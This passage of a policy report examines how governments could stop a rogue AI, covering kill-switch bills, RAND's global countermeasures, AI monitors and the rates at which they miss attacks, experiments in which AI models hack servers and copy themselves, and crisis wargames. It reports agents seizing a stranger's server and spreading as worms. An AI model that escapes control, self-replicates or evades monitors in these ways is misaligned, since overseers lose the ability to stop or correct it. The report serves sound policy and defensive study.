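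The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could act before any incident, but it would have to show that a catastrophe was likely and close, which companies would surely dispute. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them, but it contains no shutdown order. The guidelines could help victims like the Leeds firm more than a shutdown order would, because the firm must first find out whose agent it is dealing with.

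| Bill | Who could order a stop | When | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of homeland security | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The developer | In an emergency | Fast-track attempt failed in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of commerce | At imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan is rewriting it |
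| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody; it would produce guidelines | Not applicable | Not passed |

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, considers the discussion premature and would prefer mandatory monitoring. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet seize computers by themselves and resist shutdown. The Hugging Face agents did take over a stranger's server, but nobody has shown that OpenAI could not stop them once it knew. A kill switch is of little use to an operator who has not noticed the problem, so the case for monitoring is strong whether or not Congress also requires a switch.

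In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals cited by ITPro, 79% said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Neither kill switch bill would fix that, because both are aimed at developers of advanced models, not at customers like the marketing company in Toronto.

By early December, Congress had passed neither bill. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended on January 3, when unfinished bills lapse. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, had introduced a House bill on September 24 with the same name as Kennedy's. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on December 4, reported that there was no clear consensus on which ideas might be included in a final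 law.

The next Congress looks more favourable. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Lieu will join the House leadership. But lawmakers still disagree about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding certain requirements. Giella reports that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Democrats would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so a kill switch law will need Republican support.

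## Technical assessments of stopping an AI system that has spread worldwide

An order to shut down an AI system works only if the company that receives it still controls every copy. Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers a case in which nobody controls every copy. The system has spread to computers around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and the US government. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer says that people kept proposing "wild options" for this situation without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

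Vermeer looked only at measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Three qualified: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI that competes with the rogue system or hunts it. He left out missile strikes and high-power microwaves because he doubted that anyone could use them globally. He also left out local steps, such as cutting the power to a data center, although he thinks they would probably be better where the targets can be identified.

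### An electromagnetic pulse

Few measures would let one country disable as much hardware as quickly as exploding a nuclear weapon in space. The explosion sends a burst of electromagnetic energy toward the ground. The fastest part of this pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and antennas, which can burn out connected components. A slower part can damage power lines and transformers.

Nobody knows whether an electromagnetic pulse would disable the hardware the AI system runs on, and Vermeer thinks the only way to find out would be to set off a weapon. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Large data centers are probably among the better shielded buildings. The power grid is more exposed, so the pulse might stop a data center by cutting off its electricity, at least until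 its backup generators started.

The attack would also take many weapons, because each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attacker would have to pause between explosions to let the atmosphere recover.

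People would lose the electricity, communications and computers they would need to fight the AI. If the AI recovered first, from shielded machines or backups, the attack would have helped it. Other nuclear powers might fire back without waiting to see the result, because they would detect American warheads exploding overhead and their own infrastructure failing, as they would expect at the start of a nuclear war. The United States could try to warn them, but they would have to believe the warning within a very short time.

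The plan makes sense only if the pulse does enough damage to the AI, the United States has enough weapons, the pulse harms people less than it harms the AI, and no nuclear power retaliates. Even if each condition independently had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only about 6%. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable, and his doubt seems justified.

### A global internet shutdown

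Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to stop existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet.

One option is to interfere with internet routing. The networks that make up the internet continually announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a small number of very large "backbone" providers connect the rest. If nearly all of these providers withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to take control of them all at the same moment, and many are in other countries.

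The second is to disable the domain name system, which translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations run the root servers at the top of this system. Nine are headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so an American government might manage this more easily. However, many other servers store copies of the directory, and most lookups would keep working for up to a day. A program can also connect by number without looking up a name, so an AI needs the names much less than people do.

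The third is to disconnect the cables and the exchange points, which are buildings where networks pass traffic to one another. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the busiest ones would slow traffic and might isolate some regions, but Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, points out that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, though he expects the AI would keep spreading.

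All three methods would leave existing copies running, so somebody would still have to find and delete them, and organize the search without the internet. Banks, factories, emergency services and armed forces would lose systems they depend on. Russia's strikes on a few data centers in Ukraine were enough to affect missile warnings there. A government that suddenly lost its missile warnings and undersea cables might reasonably suspect a military attack, especially if it learned that the United States was responsible.

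A worldwide shutdown would work best against an AI that couldn't get around the damage, but less extreme measures could probably stop an AI that limited. An AI capable enough to justify the shutdown might well find other routes.

### AI that competes with or hunts the rogue system

Vermeer credits his RAND colleague Edward Geist with the idea of "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into computers and keep running there. Vermeer assumes that this ability would exist, because the rogue AI would already have it, but a government might still not have a tested program ready to use.

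Digital vermin would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Their makers could include a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first. A hunter/killer may need as much independence as its opponent in order to win, and the limits that keep it under human control could make it lose. Its advantage would be that a government could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power one machine at a time.

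These tools would do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but could still do a lot. Digital vermin would slow down every computer they occupied, including those in hospitals, and a hunter/killer might delete the wrong programs or escape control itself. The tools would also enter foreign computers without permission. A foreign government that found an American program spreading through its networks would have trouble telling whether it was there to stop the AI or to commit sabotage.

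Vermeer considers using AI tools to hunt the rogue AI more likely to work than his other two options, but highly speculative. He suggests using these tools first and then shutting down the internet to stop the surviving copies from spreading. The shutdown could hinder the tools, because it would also cut them off from machines they hadn't yet searched and from the data centers that gave them their advantage. Gruetzemacher would cut off the AI's computers and networks first, then use hunting tools to remove what remained.

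Vermeer concludes that none of the three is a reliable solution. He recommends that governments concentrate on prevention and agree on plans before a crisis. Many countries could then act at once on their own territory, for example by switching off particular data centers, which would do less harm than one country acting in all the others. Agreed plans would also reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, because each government would know what the others were doing.

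### The technical limits of kill switches

A kill switch is much milder than any of these measures, but it works only on computers that its owner controls. Leading models already run across several data centers, and The Indian Express (2026) notes that these have backup systems designed to keep work going when something fails. A developer can deal with this by building a switch that covers all of its own sites, but the switch still won't reach stolen copies or downloaded copies of public models.

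Commercial switches for individual agents have the same limit. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce switch that can halt a single agent or a whole company account and block the passwords and keys the agent uses. The switch could stop the Toronto company's agent from using the company's own accounts, but would not cancel a password the agent had stolen in Leeds.

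In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that run only with a valid license, so that withdrawing the license would stop any model running on them. Some versions of this technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to bypass. Countries would also have to agree to put them in all advanced chips, and chips already in use would still lack them.

Whoever has to press the off switch may hesitate if shutting down the model would also stop a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's appointment system. The switch is also a tempting target for hackers, who could use it to cause the same disruption on purpose.

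Stopping such a system depends above all on someone noticing the problem in time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it is easier to design an alarm for an incident after it has happened.

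Anthropic ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitors caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

### RAND's advice on preparing for an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, covers what governments and companies can do before an AI system spreads worldwide.

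On detection, the study found that governments and developers did not agree on what counts as loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Developers did most of the testing and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. The study recommends a shared definition, standard tests and better exchange of information, including tracking who has large amounts of computing power. Tracking computing power would help authorities find a large model but would be much less useful against a small one that runs on ordinary equipment.

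Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to write escalation procedures that state who must make each decision, and to practice them. They also ask governments to consider requiring incident reports, protect employees who report dangers, and improve coordination between countries.

Other groups have tried to supply the missing thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a scale on which level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems in real use, and level 4 includes measurable harm and deliberate concealment. At level 5, the highest, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. The Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this scale because it did measurable harm but came from an internal test. *When should an AI incident trigger an international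 response*, a post on LessWrong, proposes eight criteria that officials would apply in order before involving other countries. Officials would have to apply them quickly because, according to the post, escalation must come early enough for countries to contain the incident together.

The RAND study describes firewalls and malware detection as essential to containment but possibly insufficient, especially if the AI has gained control of a lot of resources before anyone notices. It recommends measures that developers can apply quickly and adjust, more research on containment, and better protection of model weights against theft. Protecting the weights is probably the most valuable of these, because a developer's kill switch cannot stop a stolen copy.

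Gruetzemacher proposes matching containment to the danger. His lowest class of response affects at most one data center. The middle class shuts down groups of data centers or parts of the network, and the highest shuts down infrastructure such as the power supply, which could harm billions of people. The surest way to keep dormant copies from restarting afterward would be to leave the networks disconnected and replace the equipment, but he doubts governments would do this except after a near-existential disaster.

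### Whether AI systems can spread on their own yet

Skeptics can fairly object that Vermeer's scenario assumes abilities that no AI system has shown. Besides copying itself, his rogue AI would have to survive without people to maintain its hardware, have access to important physical systems, and have goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control. They judged the overall case "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They rated the evidence on self-replication "speculative" because the only two studies they had on it gave conflicting results. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results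 outside the laboratory. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the reviewers were not inclined to dismiss the danger. But the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and the evidence on self-replication has changed a great deal since then.

In May 2026, Palisade Research reported the first experiment in which AI models broke into a computer and copied themselves onto it without help (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Each model received one instruction and a deliberately vulnerable server. A run succeeded if the copy on the new machine could answer requests. Qwen3.6-27B, a public model small enough to run on a single high-end chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months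 earlier. The Claude models copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights.

In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each new copy attacked the next machine. This was a single successful chain, so it doesn't show how often such chains succeed. With a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If those chances were independent, about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed on all three machines.

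Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff might pause an agent before it finished its first copy if the monitor noticed the break-in as it began. Most companies would be much slower. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that put the median time to detect an intrusion at ten days.

The servers in this experiment were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion alarm, and a stored password that gave access to the whole machine. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. On the open internet it would have to find a vulnerable server with suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle now.

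A second experiment partly removed that obstacle. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. The worm ran a public model on machines with suitable chips. Copies on weaker machines sent their requests to the machines running the model, so the worm could also spread to simple connected devices. Over 15 runs of a week each, it copied itself to an average of 20 machines, or 62% of the network.

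Guan and colleagues stress that such a worm has no single point of control. But it depends on machines with suitable chips, and a defender who disconnected all of them would leave the other copies without a model. The worm could also read published warnings and use them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Companies that take weeks to install security updates would be exposed to such a worm.

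Anthropic reported on October 12 that even the chips may soon matter less. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic tested whether small models could spread among poorly secured devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests where Anthropic had removed some security barriers. The company estimated that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that Anthropic had not shown any system spreading among real household devices.

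Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less new than it seems. Ordinary worms have long spread without a central off switch, and WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. But defenders could stop such a worm by fixing the flaws it used, whereas an AI worm can look for another way in.

It is also easier for a model to copy itself than to keep running for long. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* notes that renting a server usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, thinks unauthorized copying may be more likely inside an AI company, where the computers are already set up to run powerful models. A model that can copy itself also won't necessarily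 try. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that no model had spontaneously tried to replicate in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. But a criminal could tell a model to copy itself, as the researchers did.

The evidence therefore makes a troublesome AI worm much more believable than the system in Vermeer's paper. The models that could hide on household devices are currently weak, and the strongest need data centers that authorities can find and switch off. This protection will shrink as small models improve.

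### How thorough a clean-up would have to be

The faster an AI system copies itself, the larger the share of copies that defenders must remove in each clean-up to stop the number from growing. For example, if the number of copies doubles every day, one copy becomes 128 in a week, so a weekly clean-up must remove at least 127 of every 128 copies, or about 99.2%. A daily clean-up would need to remove at least half.

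To keep the number of copies from growing, each clean-up must remove at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ of them, where n is the number of doublings between clean-ups. Anthropic's researchers thought that copies on household devices might take days to double, which would make the task easier.

| Time for copies to double | Share to remove in a daily clean-up | Share to remove in a weekly clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 99.2% |
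| 3 days | 21% | 80% |
| 7 days | 9% | 50% |

The worm that Guan and colleagues built grew from one machine to about 21 in a week. A weekly clean-up would have had to remove about 95% of the copies to stop their number from growing, although a real network would probably have fewer weaknesses for the worm to use.

The model assumes that the AI never runs out of computers. If only 10,000 machines in the world were both vulnerable and able to run it, an AI that started from one copy and doubled daily would fill them all in two weeks and then stop growing. Removing 90% of the copies every week would not eliminate it, because the remaining 1,000 would fill the empty machines again in less than four days.

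If defenders secure each machine as they clean it, the 1,000 copies left after the first clean-up would have nowhere to spread, and further clean-ups would reduce them to 100, then 10, then one. Removing 90% of the copies each time would then be enough, well below the 99.2% in the simple model. However, securing a machine means closing every way in, which is difficult against an attacker that tries another route when one fails.

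The model also treats all copies as equally easy to find. If one copy in 100 is always on a machine that nobody can reach, such as a server in an uncooperative country, a weekly clean-up can remove at most 99% of copies. With daily doubling, the number of copies would still grow by 28% a week. Dormant copies would have a similar effect. An AI that noticed the clean-ups might also hide more of its copies or spread faster after each one. But some copies would fail on their own, because people turn off their computers, replace them or run out of disk space.

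## Exercises and wargames on how states respond

No government has yet faced AI agents that are killing its citizens and spreading around the world, so researchers have to study how one would respond through wargames and tabletop exercises. In these, officials and experts receive a fictional crisis, take the roles of the people who would handle it, and decide what to do.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

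Smith and colleagues used a scenario called Robot Insurgency in the RAND exercises on a massive cyberattack of uncertain origin. They ran it four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025, in two-hour sessions. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

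Fifty people took part, with 11 to 14 in each session. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including several who had held very senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth session had worked in government, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The results therefore reflect analysts' thinking at least as much as officials'.

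In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the US government doesn't know who is responsible. In every session the players argued about who was most likely behind the attacks, because the response they wanted depended on who had done it.

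| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

The players considered using force against another state before they knew the cause. The scenario had the government weighing military options against states that seemed to be involved. But the players' plans for confronting China depended on China being responsible, and Smith and colleagues do not describe any group deciding to attack in the first turn. The danger is that a government confidently blames the wrong state. If the United States mobilized around Taiwan over an attack that China had not made, it could hardly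 ask China for close cooperation a week later.

The players had a reason to wait because they were unsure who the culprit was, but they said that uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Even these steps were hard to plan, because the players wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure first but did not know which that was, or whether the government could shut down some machines without shutting down all of them.

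The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate. All four groups now considered cooperation with China vital, and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such an emergency. They still did not trust China, and wanted ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the United States during the crisis.

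All four groups also wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, one of the report's authors, has elsewhere judged unlikely to be viable. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage. In two sessions they disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, since people might also wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

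The crisis also got much worse in the week between the turns, so the change between them doesn't isolate the effect of attribution. The first turn is better evidence, because players explained what they would do under each possible cause. The exercise then told them the cause, which may be harder to learn in a real crisis. After the Hugging Face breach, the victim guessed wrongly about the attacker's model and learned the truth only when OpenAI came forward. If agents had escaped everyone's control, there might be no operator who knew enough to come forward.

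### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, designed a wargame that changed only one thing, whereas Robot Insurgency changed several at once. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams to act as American military planners. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, the fictional country of Dakastan, a US ally, is in a territorial dispute with its fictional neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random and kept the rest of the scenario the same.

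All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. Two of those three also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the crew's bodies. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of which scenario they read, random assignment would have given the crewed aircraft to exactly those three only about 3% of the time (1 in 35).

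The players' discussions help explain the difference. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". When a crew had been lost, players talked about their duty to bring home the dead and the need to impose consequences for killing Americans. Even so, these teams tried to limit the violence. One argued over whether to use force at all, then chose to destroy a single missile launcher from friendly airspace. Another chose to hit military hangars, hoping to kill fewer people.

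Three of the four teams that lost a drone worried about looking weak, though Lin-Greenberg had expected them to care little about it. They proposed measures such as a show of force near the disputed area and fighter escorts for later drone flights. One team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, so it might not have shown restraint after a second shootdown.

Because the whole crew died, the wargame could not show whether the players were reacting to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar scenario in which the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose stronger responses for the crewed aircraft than for the drone, even when the pilot survived.

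The same restraint is less certain to protect other machines. A Predator cost just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for an MC-12, and one player called the Predator "mostly disposable". A large AI data center can cost billions of dollars, its chips may be hard to replace, and an attack on it may kill people, as Russia's strike on Datagroup did. A government that lost a data center might well feel more like the teams that lost a crew.

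### Fewer reprisals or more attacks

If governments do not go to war over machines, as these results suggest, replacing pilots with drones makes a crisis less likely to escalate. But a government that expects no reprisal also has less reason to hold its fire. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, and reports that another of his wargames showed leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

The owner of a drone may also take more risks, sending it where they would not send a pilot. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, calls this a moral hazard and says he expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. UNIDIR (2023) is more worried, warning that armed drones may make leaders think force carries little risk, and that their use could aggravate a crisis between states or even cause one.

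Both effects can be real, and which one matters more depends on their size. Suppose that shooting down a crewed aircraft leads to airstrikes half the time, and shooting down a drone leads to them 5% of the time. Ten drone shootdowns would then lead to as many airstrikes, on average, as one shootdown of a crewed aircraft. If states shot down 20 drones for every crewed aircraft they would otherwise have shot down, the switch to drones would double the number of airstrikes. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

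The 5% would probably not stay constant either. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to bring harsher responses once the losses start to hamper a state's military operations, which would happen sooner for a state with a small fleet.

### The Global Hawk and the Reaper

Turkey and Russia provided a close real-life parallel to the wargame. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

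The American case that came closest to war began on June 20, 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. Relations were already bad because President Trump had left the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident could have started a broader war, and that it didn't because the aircraft was a drone.

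Trump's own account differs slightly. He wrote on Twitter the next day that the military had been ready to hit three sites, and that he had called off the attack with ten minutes to go after a general told him 150 people might die. He called that toll disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. So the absence of an American crew mattered, but so did the number of Iranians the strikes would have killed, and he might have gone ahead against an empty radar site. None of Lin-Greenberg's four drone teams recommended strikes, but the US government nearly launched them.

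The United States instead carried out a cyberattack on Iran, which American officials said reduced Iran's ability to target oil tankers. A cyberattack can punish a rival without killing anyone, but the public may never hear of it. A report in The Republic of Agora (2025) describes exercises in which American players had to respond to a Russian cyberattack. The players struggled to say what would count as proportional, and one wanted a visible response because nobody would know about a covert one.

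Iran also seems to have distinguished between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said that a crewed American patrol plane had been flying near the drone and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If so, the lower risk of reprisal for shooting down a drone may have saved the crew's lives, but it may also have made Iran more willing to shoot at the drone.

On March 14, 2023, two Russian fighter jets intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. The US military said the jets dumped fuel on the drone several times before one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, published the drone's video, and said it would keep flying wherever international law allowed. The two defense ministers spoke by phone the next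 day. The United States announced no military retaliation.

The wargame would lead us to expect this restraint, but the absence of a crew was not the only reason for it. Russia has nuclear weapons, the United States was trying to stay out of the war in Ukraine, and the collision may have been an accident, although the harassment was deliberate. Russia later decorated the pilots, so the American response does not seem to have made it regret the episode.

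A state does not always respond with force when it loses a crew. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region, but President Nixon did not order a strike. All three of the wargame's crewed-aircraft teams recommended a strike, but they were playing military planners, whose recommendations a president may reject.

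### Exercises on attacks against AI systems

Exercises in 2025 and 2026 began to include attacks on AI systems. Defense One (2026) describes a July war game about Taiwan for members of the US Congress, in which the final scenario was a prompt injection attack on an AI system.

In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, another wargame from 2026, an AI agent played China. It attacked logistics systems that use AI, the data used to train models, and the information that models receive. CSIS was impressed by how well the agent imitated Beijing, and suggests building others to play Tehran, Moscow or Pyongyang. This could help with wargames' small samples, because an agent can play the same crisis hundreds of times. But nobody can check its choices against Chinese decisions in a war that has not happened, and it may simply reproduce what American analysts have written about China, in which case more runs would repeat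 any mistakes in their views.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers in a crisis caused by the misuse of an advanced AI model. They had to decide when the incident was serious enough to escalate, and they depended on the model's developer for much of the information. If the developer is in another country, a European government may have to make that decision using facts supplied by a company with its own interests to protect.

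Commercial interests can also shape an exercise. On April 27, 2026, the US Army invited 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon, from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the aim was to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defense. Breaking Defense describes the exercise as a loose seminar in which each executive suggested how to handle a hypothetical conflict and then answered questions. The Army now plans to buy some of the AI tools suggested at the exercise and test them in two units. The executives' advice may be good, but companies that sell such tools were always likely to recommend them.

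A second RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, comes closest to addressing whether to stop a rival's AI project. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In the second turn, an American company claimed to have achieved AGI first and asked the government for support.

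The players' recommendations depended on what they feared most. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about the dangers of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage were also more willing to consider steps that might destabilize relations between the two countries. The players could not check whether the first country would gain such an advantage, or even whether the company's claim was true.

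This matters for the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. In Two Moonshots, the players most convinced that coming second would be a disaster were also the most likely to favour action against China's project. If Chinese leaders reasoned the same way, they would probably not take the loss of their own project as calmly as Lin-Greenberg's players took the loss of a Predator drone. Two Moonshots could not test this because nobody played China.

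### What wargames can and cannot show

Wargames are best at showing how people reason and what they discover they don't know. Girven, writing for RAND's center on AGI, describes the purpose of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". The Robot Insurgency players had no list of infrastructure to disconnect and no agreed way to reach China, and it didn't take a large sample to learn this. If experienced officials cannot find such things in a two-hour exercise, they may not find them in a real emergency either, and a government can start preparing them now.

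Wargame results can also contradict the designer's expectations. Lin-Greenberg's players worried more about American credibility after losing a drone than his theory predicted. He could learn this because observers recorded the teams' discussions as well as their decisions.

These wargames cannot give the probability of war. If a quarter of all such teams would recommend strikes after losing a drone, four teams chosen at random would still all decline about 32% of the time. Even if half of all teams would recommend strikes, all four would decline about 6% of the time. So there could be a serious risk of strikes even though none of the four teams recommended them. The contrast with the other three teams is still good evidence that a crew makes a difference.

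More sessions would narrow this range, but still nobody would die if the players chose badly. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short deadlines may make players more willing to take risks than they would be in a real crisis. His players were also all American, and Katunian officers might care more about a drone if their country owned only five.

A more basic limit is that escalation takes at least two sides, and both Robot Insurgency and *Wargame of Drones* had players on only one. The team that chose to destroy a single Katunian launcher considered this a moderate response, but nobody played Katunia, so the game couldn't show whether Katunia would have agreed. Lin-Greenberg deliberately left out the second side because an organizer who rules on what each side's moves achieve can unintentionally steer the result. A two-sided game would show whether the fighting spread, but the organizer's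 rulings would partly determine the outcome.

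## The theory of deterring rival AI projects by threat of sabotage

In the Two Moonshots exercise, players who feared coming second were more willing to act against a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect real governments to feel the same fear and argue that it could help keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares training data, at the time.

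### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The only state with it could invent weapons faster than its rivals could copy them. It might, for example, build missile defenses good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack. Its rivals would then have little to threaten it with, and could not safely rely on its promise to be peaceful. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that no major power would wait for this to happen.

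They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research and engineering for the next generation of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They add that the leading state could lose control of the AI it had built, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

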